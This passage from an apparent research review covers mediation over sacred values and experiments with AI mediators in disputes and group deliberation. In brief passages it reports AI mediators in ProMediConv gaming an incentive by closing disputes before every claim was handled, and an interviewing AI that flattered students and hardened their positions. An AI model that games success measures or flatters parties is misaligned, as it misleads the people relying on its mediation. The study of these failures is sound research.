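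Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people with such values respond to offers. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Each person read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one of the experiments with settlers, the versions were:

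- **Basic deal:** Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states.
- **Deal with money:** the United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **Deal with a symbolic concession:** the Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

The symbolic concession changed little in practice, because the basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel.

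All the participants opposed the compromises, but only some treated the issue as sacred. Among the settlers, 46 per cent said that giving up part of the Land of Israel was never permissible, however great the benefit. Comparable views were held by 54 per cent of the students and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees.

The added benefit lowered anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who did not treat the issue as sacred, as a bargaining model would predict, but raised both among those who did. Ginges and colleagues had predicted this increase. They argued that people follow a moral rule against measuring a sacred value on the same scale as ordinary goods, and that a larger incentive makes breaking that rule more obvious. The effect does not depend on money, since opposition also rose in versions where the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity.

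Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among students who held the issue sacred, a symbolic Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust (odds ratio 0.52). If 20 per cent would otherwise have reacted that way, about 11 per cent would do so with the concession. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three-quarters. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would lead to peace, so they seem to have worked by offering recognition rather than by showing that the other side would carry out the deal in good faith.

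However, people who are less angry about a deal would not necessarily accept it. The deals were hypothetical, and the participants were not negotiating. The experiments show that symbolic concessions can soften opposition to a deal, but not that they can create a zone of possible agreement.

Some of the same researchers have since found the effect elsewhere. *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows*, in The University Record, describes a 2010 study in which Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as a sacred right were more violently opposed to giving it up when the deal included economic aid or an easing of sanctions. Replications by independent teams would be stronger evidence.

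Some psychologists have questioned how firm such values are and called them "pseudosacred", because people in earlier laboratory experiments, mostly North American students, compromised fairly easily on supposedly absolute commitments. Ginges and colleagues replied that those experiments used unrealistic scenarios about matters not central to the participants' lives.

A later study, *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, suggests that even a conflict over sacred values can leave room for a deal. It used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to estimate how each group valued 256 possible agreements. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular ones included freedom of movement, access to holy sites, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people, and they generally did better than deals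 built around a Palestinian state with territorial gains. But a deal that suits each group as a whole may still be unacceptable to many individual members, including those with the power to block it.

A mediator should ask what lies behind a refusal, because some refusals come with a condition that the mediator can explore. In 2006 the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad told researchers that if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, "then we can talk about negotiating" over the right of return. Three years later Ramadan Shallah, the leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, said in an interview quoted in *What Sustains Wars* that he would never accept a state of Israel, and he attached no such condition to his refusal.

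### Searching, deciding and stopping

These studies are most useful to a mediator who is still looking for a compromise. A mediator can ask the parties for their own proposals and find out whether a refusal is absolute before anyone mentions money. The order matters because an offer of money can bring an ordinary opponent closer to a deal but push someone with a sacred value further away. If a party angrily rejects payment for something sacred, the mediator learns little about whether an apology or an act of recognition would work.

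There is a fairly good case for letting a mediator make a binding decision if mediation fails when the parties would otherwise have to fight over the same thing, as in a lawsuit. They need a result anyway, and a ruling may leave them better off than a trial. The case is poor when either party could walk away, like the house buyer and seller. Either way, an AI mediator would need both parties' consent to become the arbitrator, as the professional rules require of a human.

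Researchers have hardly tested what happens when a mediator tells the parties that no deal exists. The Buffalo mediators threatened to end the hearing in about 1 per cent of their speaking turns in joint sessions, but they did so to extract concessions. In an experiment without a mediator, people tended to avoid an option labelled "Impasse", which suggests that the wording of a mediator's message could matter.

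The closest test, *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* by Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, examines a mediator that gives up by design. Pairs of people divided a resource, each knowing only their own strength, much as in the model by Hörner and colleagues. Participants were more honest with a mediator than with each other, as the theory predicts. But peace was no more frequent, even when a computer followed the theoretically best policy, because small departures from full honesty were enough to undo the benefit. A policy of quitting that works in theory may therefore fail with real people.

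In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give some pairs a buyer's limit of $225,000 and a seller's limit of $240,000, so that no price works, and give others limits of $245,000 and $243,000, so that a narrow range does. A mediator who could see only what the parties disclosed would tell a random half of each group that further talks were unlikely to help. The researchers should then measure the parties' gains and losses as well as the number of agreements, because preventing an agreement saves a pair $15,000 in the first group but costs a pair $2,000 in the second.

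## Experiments with AI mediators in two-party disputes

Researchers have begun to test AI mediators on people as well as on written disputes. The experiments below show how language models behave when talks go badly, and under what conditions people will tell an AI what they hide from the other side. They cannot show whether an AI mediator would recognise a dispute that has no solution, because none of them includes a dispute known to be of that kind.

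### An argument over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch (2026) report the experiment closest to real mediation in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They paid 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute with a customer. The customer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller believed the customer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. The language model GPT-4o always played the customer, and the sellers learned this only afterwards.

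The buyer and seller negotiated over four issues: the size of the refund (full, partial or none), whether the buyer would remove their review, whether the seller would remove theirs, and who would apologise. Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show what mattered most. On average, they gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting the buyer's review removed. Hale and Gratch fixed the buyer's points in advance, giving 57 to the refund.

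Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a human novice recruited online, and some had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points and could write in the shared chat after each message from either side. For the AI, a small model read the conversation and rated the need to step in from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, a larger model wrote a message. The instructions for both humans and AI listed reasons to intervene, including personal attacks, deadlock and unreasonable demands. Once the buyer and seller had exchanged eight messages, either could walk away.

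| Mediator | Disputes | Walk-aways | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = .53). The counts are compatible with the AI mediator lowering the impasse rate by about 25 percentage points compared with no mediator, or raising it by about 11.

The effect on emotions was clearer. Another model rated the emotions in the sellers' messages on a scale from 0 to 1. Average negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. It did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. The comparison with unmediated disputes matters because anger often fades by itself after a peak. The ratings are not very reliable. They correlated moderately with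 people's judgments of anger (0.58) but not with their judgments of fear (0.03), which the measure also included.

The AI also suggested trades more often, after 38 per cent of the disputants' messages, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. In one case, it asked whether the buyer would apologise briefly if the seller removed a review and gave a 20 per cent store credit. A human mediator in a similar position wrote only that both sides would have to compromise. Hale and Gratch suggest that proposing trades so often may place AI mediators closer to evaluative mediation.

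These suggestions may have helped the two sides find better deals. When the two sides cared about different issues, and so had more to gain from trading, they tended to earn more total points with an AI mediator than with a human one, though the evidence is marginal (p = .056). The totals also count each walk-away as zero, so a higher total may reflect more deals rather than better ones.

### When walking away counts as failure

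Sellers could earn up to $3 on top of their basic pay, depending on the points they won, but earned no bonus if either side walked away. Human mediators earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3 for an agreement and no bonus without one. The AI earned no bonus, but Hale and Gratch told it to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement". If a mediator had correctly advised a seller to leave, the results would have counted this as a failure, and a human mediator would also have lost the bonus. In *ProMediConv* (2026), a test with simulated parties, some AI mediators exploited a similar incentive by closing disputes before they had dealt with every claim.

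Judged by points alone, all 87 walk-aways were missed agreements. Both parties score zero if either walks away. If the buyer instead gets a partial refund and the seller wins every other issue, the buyer scores 28.5 points and the seller scores at least 50, however the seller divided their points.

Yet more than half of the disputes ended that way. Some sellers may have been right to leave because they cared enough about something the points left out, such as not rewarding a customer they thought dishonest. The experiment cannot distinguish these sellers from those who lost their temper and gave up a deal they wanted. In one failed dialogue, the two sides had agreed that the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund, and only the reviews and apologies were unsettled. The seller then wrote, "I don't negotiate with customers like this", and the AI buyer ended the talks.

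The AI buyer may have been harder to settle with than a person. The scenario comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated disputes with participants from over 75 countries, and only about 18 per cent of those disputes ended in impasse. The results may therefore not carry over to a dispute between two people.

This mediator knew both sides' points, so if no deal had been possible, it would have had most of the information needed to recognize that. It could speak only in the shared chat, so it would have had to tell both sides at once. That announcement would have revealed less than the same one in the house sale, where price was the only issue. The four issues allow 48 packages, and a buyer who hears that none of them suits both sides still doesn't know whether the refund or the review was the obstacle. The mediator's information could also go out of date.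 When participants restated their preferences after the talks, the new rankings correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.58).

### Does stepping in amount to predicting an impasse?

Earlier studies asked models to comment on disputes without taking part in them. Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, gave GPT-4o 50 short written disputes and a list of 13 kinds of intervention. Raters judged its choices at least as good as those of human volunteers in 62 per cent of cases. They preferred the model's choice in 22 cases and the human's in 19, which is close to a tie. The model did better at writing the messages, which raters judged at least as good as the human ones in 84 per cent of cases. The human writers were co-authors of the study and had no training in mediation.

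Tan and colleagues labelled one type of dispute "Impossible", meaning only that the parties were deadlocked. In their example, a customer wants a laptop repaired and the manufacturer refuses because it blames the customer for the damage, though a discounted repair might suit both. The 13 interventions include helping the parties evaluate their alternatives to a settlement, but none involves telling them that no deal exists. Each test ended with the mediator's message, so it could not show how the parties would have responded.

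*AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a model stepped in more often in KODIS disputes that ended in impasse. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results. GPT-4 read each of 1,782 disputes one exchange at a time and scored the need for a mediator from one to ten. The average score was 5.51 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.16 in those the parties resolved.

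This does not predict an impasse, because the averages cover whole conversations, including the last exchanges, when the parties may already be trading insults or announcing that they will leave. A prediction would have to use only the early messages.

Even with whole conversations, a warning based on the score would often be wrong. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 4.3 would catch about 76 per cent of the failures and wrongly flag about 24 per cent of the successes. Since only 18 per cent of KODIS disputes fail, every 100 disputes would produce about 14 correct warnings and 20 false ones. A mediator that ended the talks at each warning would cut off more disputes that were going to settle than ones that were going to fail.

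Even a perfect prediction of impasse would not show that no acceptable deal existed. GPT-4's scores also rose with the frustration that the parties reported, whether or not they settled. It would therefore probably give a high score to a furious pair with a good deal available, and a low one to the house buyer and seller if they were polite, even though no price suits them both. GPT-4 was given only the conversation, so it could not compare the two sides' limits unless they stated them.

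The same researchers asked 106 people to compare the model's interventions with those of human novices, and 71 preferred the model's. These raters were not parties to the disputes, so they could judge which messages sounded helpful but not which ones worked.

The researchers recorded 98 live disputes with human mediators and asked GPT-4o when it would have stepped in. In the half where the human's timing was closer to the model's, 11 per cent of disputes ended in impasse, compared with 29 per cent in the other half. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .08), and easy disputes could explain it, because when the parties get on well, the human and the model both stay silent and the dispute settles anyway. Hale and Gratch's later experiment is a better test because an AI mediator took part, and impasses did not drop significantly.

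### Interviewing one party before the talks

A mediator can learn more about a party's limits in private. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes an AI system that interviews a party before mediation begins. Human mediators often skip this step. In a survey by Wissler and Hinshaw, 34 per cent of mediators in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases held no substantive talks with the parties beforehand.

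In Bergen and Kraus's first experiment, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and the other 18 talked to a professional mediator. The AI was better at working out what the students wanted, with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed the student's views in about 37 per cent of its messages, compared with 19 per cent for the human mediators. Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI (up 0.20 on a five-point scale) and as less important after talking to a human mediator (down 0.36). If people concede less on issues they consider important, a flattering mediator could eliminate a narrow zone of possible agreement before the talks begin, as an agent's commission can.

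Bergen and Kraus then changed the instructions so that the AI challenged vague answers and asked students how likely their plans were to succeed and what they would do if those plans failed. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 17 per cent. Trust in the AI no longer rose significantly, which may be because it pushed back, although the sample was small. The question about backup plans is especially useful when a deal may be impossible, because it makes a party think about its outside option.

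On its own, this system cannot detect when no deal is acceptable to both sides, because it has no information about the other side's preferences. Bergen and Kraus plan to run it for every party to a dispute and give the reports to a human mediator. The mediator could then compare the parties' limits without revealing either party's to the other, but only if both had stated theirs honestly. The mediator would still have to decide what to tell them. The students never negotiated, and the researchers had designed the roommates' preferences so that a deal good for everyone existed.

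### Sharing secrets after a deal

People may be more honest with a confidential AI once they have a deal to fall back on. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In one group, after a pair had agreed on a deal, an AI interviewed each party separately for three minutes and proposed a replacement. If either party rejected it, the original deal stood.

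Both parties accepted in 65 of the 75 pairs. In 73 of the 75, the AI left the price unchanged and added terms on matters such as the payment date and who would handle the transfer. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in a group without the AI. Some of the difference may come from the extra attention this group received, since the other group had no interview.

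Already having a deal gives the parties a reason to be open. Before agreeing on a price, a buyer who needs the domain for a product launch will hide the deadline, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. After they agree, the buyer can mention the deadline safely, since the original deal stands unless both choose to replace it.

An AI could not offer this protection if it held the same interviews before any agreement, to find out whether one was possible. Each party might then gain by misstating its limits to the AI, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies even if the interviews are confidential.

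The procedure also doesn't help parties who fail to agree, because they never reach the interview. It could even make a false agreement look better, because the parties compare the AI's proposal with the deal they have already signed rather than with having no deal. If the house buyer and seller had signed at $232,500, the AI might suggest adding the curtains, and both might accept even though they would still be worse off than with no deal.

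### A check that answers only yes or no

In *Device-Native Autonous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, Roy and Singh (2026) designed a way for software bargaining on behalf of a buyer and a seller to test for an empty zone without revealing either side's limit. Each side's program encrypts its limit, and the two programs together compute only whether the buyer's maximum is at least the seller's minimum. If it is not, the negotiation ends at once. Roy and Singh report that this check raised the success rate by 8 per cent because it removed futile talks. They treat a quick exit from an impossible negotiation as a benefit, whereas Hale and Gratch's scoring would count it as a failure.

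An AI mediator could offer the same check, but it would have to restrict how often the parties use it. If the seller's limit lay somewhere in a range of $100,000, a buyer could repeat the check with false limits, halving the range each time, and find the seller's limit to within $1,000 in seven attempts.

Even a single check gives the parties some reason to lie. A buyer willing to pay $280,000 might enter $250,000, because a "yes" would show that the seller will take $250,000 or less. The buyer risks getting a "no" when a deal is possible, so the answer is reliable only if both sides are honest.

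A check on price alone would also end the talks in the house sale before anyone mentioned early possession. A mediator could instead treat a failed check as a reason to stop discussing price and look for something else to trade.

### Making the jersey dispute impossible to settle

Researchers could build the missing test by changing what people earn when they walk away. In the original KODIS disputes, each side earned $0.70 for an impasse, about 23 per cent of the maximum bonus. A few disputes may therefore have had no deal that paid both sides more than walking away, for instance if the buyer put every point on getting the seller's review removed and the seller put every point on keeping it. Researchers could identify any such disputes from the points participants recorded.

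In Hale and Gratch's version, paying each side $1.95 to leave without a deal would be enough to rule out a compromise. That payment is worth 65 points, and no package gives both the AI buyer and a seller with average preferences more than that. In the closest package, the seller gives a full refund and keeps their review, the buyer removes theirs, and both apologise. It gives the buyer 70 points and the seller about 61. If leaving paid only $0.70, both would do better by accepting this package.

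The researchers could run both versions with people on each side and tell the mediator how much leaving was worth. A good mediator would keep looking for trades in the $0.70 version and tell the parties in the $1.95 version that both would be better off leaving. A mediator that encouraged agreement in both versions might suggest a partial refund with both reviews removed and no apologies. In the $1.95 version, that compromise would cost the buyer about $0.62 and the average seller about $0.46.

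## Experiments with AI in group deliberation

Deliberating groups usually expect a text at the end, and a language model can always write one. Researchers have tested whether people like these texts, whether AI mediation brings groups closer together, and whether the texts preserve minority views. None of the experiments below was designed to test what an AI should write when a group has no common position, but several show how a statement can hide the lack of one.

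### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The mediator is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree.

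Participants, usually in groups of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another. For each question, the procedure had these steps:

1. Each member privately wrote an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model wrote 16 candidate group statements based on the opinions.
3. A smaller model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, given that member's opinion.
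4. The system held a simulated election with the predicted rankings and kept the winner. It repeated the process to get several winning statements.
5. The members ranked these statements themselves, and a real election picked one.
6. Each member privately wrote a critique of that statement, and the system used the critiques to write revised versions in the same way.
7. The members ranked the revisions, then chose between the best revision and the original statement.

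Each question took about 15 minutes. The procedure stopped after one round of opinions and one of critiques, whether or not the members agreed.

The researchers trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on how those participants had ranked statements. Both models therefore learned which of the available statements people prefer, but not how to judge whether a group agreed on anything.

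### Did the groups move closer together?

In 75 groups, the researchers randomly chose one member to act as mediator, who earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals and had no critiques to work from.

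Tessler and colleagues measured division by asking group members, before and after the session, whether they agreed with a claim such as "Taxes are too high". They subtracted the minority's percentage from the majority's, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. After AI mediation, the average score rose by about eight points. If one member of a group of five switches sides and turns a three-to-two split into four to one, the score rises by 40 points, so the average change equals one such switch in every five discussions.

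The mediation seems to have caused this change. In another 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement, and their scores did not change. The mediator may not have needed to be an AI, since views converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

Most groups stayed divided. In the first of three main sets of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The discussions in the other 61.4 per cent also ended with a winning group statement.

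Members' own reports also suggest modest changes in their views. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of cases and had not changed in 60 per cent. When asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement two-thirds of the time and their own original opinion one-third of the time.

Endorsing a group statement is therefore different from agreeing about the question. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that members may endorse a statement because it fairly reflects a range of opinions, and call this "settled disagreement". Such a statement is honest if it makes the disagreement plain. If it uses "we believe" for a claim that two of the five members reject, it presents a false agreement, however highly they rate it.

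### Minorities and entrenched questions

The researchers also measured how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. They used a model that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, where 0 would match the majority's opinion and 1 the minority's. In the statements revised after the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

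This suggests that the critiques gave minorities some influence, but it does not show that minorities accepted the result. A member at 1 may object to a statement at 0.36 as much as to one at 0.29. Members' views also moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

The clearest evidence about questions that are hard to agree on comes from an online citizens' assembly that recruited 200 people representative of the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five of the questions, participants tended to shift in the same direction.

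| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. Opinions on the retirement age and the value of the internet showed no clear common shift either.

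On asylum, the participants moved in the same direction but still disagreed, with about half of them in favour at the end. The Brexit result does not rule out a shared statement, since people who disagree about leaving the European Union might still agree on how to treat its citizens living in Britain. It does show that the procedure can give every group a statement without shifting opinions.

### Why there is always a winner

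Like the proportional veto core, the Habermas Machine's simulated election always yields a statement, even if some members would rather have none. The second model scores each of the 16 candidate statements for each member, but the system then converts the scores into rankings, which do not show whether a member would accept any of the statements.

The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine* describes an example from the study's supplement in which five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement opposed fines for people who do not vote and proposed encouraging turnout by other means, an idea that no member had raised. Four members came to oppose fines. The fifth stopped taking part during the critique stage and still disagreed at the end. The revised statements changed only minor details.

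A developer could fix part of this fairly easily by having the AI mediator check whether every member agrees with the winning statement. Participants in the experiments also rated how much they personally agreed with each statement, and the researchers used these ratings to evaluate the system. The mediator could use the same ratings to decide what to report. If every member agreed with the winning statement, it would present it as the group's statement. Otherwise, it would say that this was the most popular draft and that some members rejected it.

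Even then, the mediator could not conclude that no acceptable statement exists, because it would have tested only the candidates the model happened to write. Suppose one in a hundred of the model's drafts would suit everyone. A set of 16 drafts would contain none of these 85 per cent of the time, but a set of 300 would miss them only 5 per cent of the time. Drafting takes a language model little time, so an AI mediator can search much more widely than a human before it tells a group that it has found nothing. It would still have to predict which drafts to show the members, since they won't read all 300.

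### Is consensus the right goal?

The philosopher Alessandro Volpe questioned in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) whether a machine that generates consensus fits Habermas's theory. Volpe raised doubts about what kind of agreement it produces, whether it includes all moral views, and what kind of rationality it assumes. Zaghouani summarises the central point in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), writing that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as a goal that people should organise deliberation to reach.

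If Volpe is right, a discussion that ends in a well-understood disagreement may have gone well, but a system trained to maximise endorsement cannot count it as a success. Palomo Hernández (2025) similarly complains in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine gives humans a secondary role in deliberation.

The objection is weaker when a group needs a joint text for practical reasons. A committee that must send the council one recommendation by Friday, for example, has a good reason to look for wording that all its members accept. The objection is stronger when the group only wants to understand its own views, because it then loses nothing by reporting that it is divided.

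Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) offer an answer in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, although they first presented the paper in April 2025 and did not write it as a reply to Volpe. They say that common ground can take several forms, including a statement of shared values, as in the original experiments, and a text like "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation.

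This would suit a mediator facing a conflict that no compromise can resolve, because the mediator could report the conflict and still give the group something useful. But Tessler and colleagues present it as a possibility and report no experiment with it. The existing system might not write such statements reliably, because it is trained to favour the statements that members rank highest, and members may prefer one that makes the group sound united.

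In a simple test, researchers could give some divided groups an ordinary statement and others a statement of the new form, then ask outsiders to read the statements and guess how the members had voted. If a group is split three to two and the readers guess five to zero, the statement has misled them. The researchers should also ask the members whether the statement describes the other side's view correctly.

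### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of AI in a much harder setting. Between April and July 2024, during the war that followed the attacks of 7 October 2023, the researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. More than 100 peacebuilders took part, from three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group held its own dialogue before all three held a joint one.

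Participants answered open questions anonymously on an online platform and voted on some of each other's answers. Software estimated the votes they had not cast. The researchers then used two methods to look for answers with support on every side.

The simpler method scores a statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group. Suppose 80 Israelis and 20 Palestinians take part. If 95 per cent of the Israelis and 60 per cent of the Palestinians agree with a statement, its overall support is 88 per cent but its score is 60. If 80 per cent of the Israelis and 75 per cent of the Palestinians agree with another statement, its overall support is only 79 per cent, but it scores 75 and ranks higher. The larger group therefore cannot give a statement a high score just by outnumbering the other, which mattered because the researchers expected unequal turnout.

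This score has a weakness when there are many groups, for example by age and religion as well as nationality. A wrong estimate for one small group can eliminate a good statement. The researchers therefore added a method from Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X that shows users' notes on posts only if people with different politics rate them as helpful. It models the vote of person p on statement s as

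μ + i<sub>p</sub> + i<sub>s</sub> + f<sub>p</sub> · f<sub>s</sub>.

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, i<sub>p</sub> is how readily this person agrees with anything, and f<sub>p</sub> · f<sub>s</sub> is how well the statement's slant matches the person's. The remaining term, i<sub>s</sub>, is the statement's appeal regardless of side. If only one side likes a statement, f<sub>p</sub> · f<sub>s</sub> accounts for most of its support, and i<sub>s</sub> stays low.

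A language model then condensed the selected answers into clear statements, following instructions to keep the participants' own words and phrases. Human experts reviewed the statements, and the participants voted on them. The process produced five joint statements to world leaders and five to residents of the region. At least 84 per cent of the participants on each side agreed with each statement.

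That figure applies to each statement separately. If up to 16 per cent of a side rejected each of the five statements to world leaders, and they were different people each time, as few as 20 per cent of that side would have accepted all five. The true share was probably much larger, but anyone who presents the five as a package should ask people to vote on the package as a whole.

This process handles failure better than the Habermas Machine because an answer must pass a threshold to advance. If no answer to a question had support from both sides, the process could return no statement. The threshold also means that the final list shows little of what the participants disagreed on, so someone who read only the ten statements could easily overestimate how close the two sides were.

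The process also left out most of the people in the conflict. The participants were peacebuilders, who had already chosen to work with the other side and were not negotiating for governments or armed groups. They also had less to lose by agreeing on demands to world leaders than by giving up territory or a claim of their own. Konya and colleagues call their work a "case study, not research" because they had little opportunity for controlled comparisons. It therefore shows that these people could agree on a joint text, but not how much the AI contributed.

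The researchers also left terms such as "occupation", which has legal significance and is central to many participants' lives, out of their own paper. They wanted any political position in the paper to come from the participants. But leaving out a word can also look like taking a side, particularly to people who consider it the accurate term. An AI mediator faces the same difficulty whenever it replaces a disputed term with a neutral one.

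### A tool that does not aim at agreement

In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that some disputes have no middle ground. In a radical moral disagreement, people's positions rest on coherent but incompatible values and are tied to their identities, and the dispute persists even under good conditions for dialogue. Abortion and immigration are typical subjects. The researchers argue that expecting people to converge on such questions is unrealistic and often inappropriate.

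Their prototype, CONSIDER, is meant to help people understand their own values and where these conflict with someone else's. It draws on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be true or partly true, or may at least help people understand their own view better. People can get any of these benefits without changing sides.

A user first picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question. The AI asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct. A separate AI agent writes a profile of an opponent, including the commitments the opponent would never give up. The researchers fix this profile before the conversation so that the opponent does not drift towards the user's views. Another agent then argues from the profile and tries to find out whether the dispute is about facts or about which values matter most. Finally,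 the system lists where the user and the opponent agree, where they disagree, and where they might agree on matters they did not discuss.

That last step produces something close to "agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Knowing whether Y is a question of fact or of values could help a mediator decide what to try next. Two people who disagree about whether a policy reduces crime may change their minds when they see better evidence. If they disagree about whether the state may punish people at all, crime figures are unlikely to help.

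CONSIDER is not a mediator, however, because only one of the two parties is a person. A real opponent might reject the profile or turn out to be more flexible than it suggests. The system also cannot discover that a dispute is irreducible, because its designers choose the topics and assume they are irreducible. A mediator that assumed this about every argument over abortion could miss possible agreements, for instance on support for new parents.

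Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and helped identify its risks, including that arguing with an AI might harden a user's views and that people might come to prefer it to arguing with other people. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested CONSIDER's effects on users.

### Minority views in large summaries

The Habermas Machine gave minorities at least their proportional weight in groups of five, where each member could write a critique. Larger exercises often rely on a single summary of hundreds of comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing such summaries. It contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well an AI summary represented it, among other qualities. The researchers trained a small model to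 imitate these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

To study people with minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. On tariffs, the summaries were less representative of people who said yes than of everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Given how the researchers rescaled the ratings, this is about 0.6 of a point on the original five-point scale. On an open question about how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

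People can be wrong about whether their view is unusual, so the researchers also used software to find opinions that differed in content from the rest. The gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was at most 0.002, so the size of the minority group does not explain the result. The software mostly picked out different people from those who felt in the minority. For example, one person who felt in the minority had only said that the effect of tariffs was uncertain, as many others had, while the software picked out someone who linked tariffs to conversations about race.

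The scoring model may explain part of the gap. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, and it might be less accurate for unusual opinions, which were rare in its training data. A lower score is also not always unfair. A summary that gives one sentence to a view held by 3 per cent of people represents them less fully than the majority, but it may describe the group correctly. If a mediator leaves that view out altogether, however, it reports an agreement that does not exist.

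Scale can make this worse. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI would write a statement for each table, combine the statements in groups of ten, and then combine the results. Suppose 300 residents oppose a plan and three of them sit at each table. If every table's statement gives only the majority view, the AI receives 100 statements in favour at the next stage and no record of the 300 opponents. If each statement records that three of the ten were opposed and why, the final text can include their objection.

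*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially those who were sceptical about AI. A statement that accurately reflects the participants' views may therefore misrepresent the wider community.

### How vague wording produces a false agreement

A summary can mention everyone and still report a false agreement if people understand its words differently. Suppose a group divided over compulsory voting endorses the sentence "The government should take firm but fair steps to raise turnout." Supporters of compulsory voting take it to mean a £20 fine for not voting, and would consider anything less a failure. Opponents take it to mean reminder letters and would reject any fine, so no policy satisfies both sides.

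Everyone can endorse a text if each member finds at least one reading of it acceptable, but real agreement requires one reading that all of them accept. The more readings a text allows, the more these two conditions differ. For example, suppose each of five members has an even chance of accepting any given reading, independently of the others, and endorses the text if they accept at least one.

| Possible readings | Chance that all five endorse the text | Chance that one reading suits all five |
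|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 72% | 12% |

With four readings, about five in six unanimous endorsements would be false agreements. The true proportion could be very different, because real people do not always read a text the way that suits them best, and their opinions are not independent. But the example shows why a system that selects statements for endorsement may gradually select vaguer ones, even if nobody intends it.

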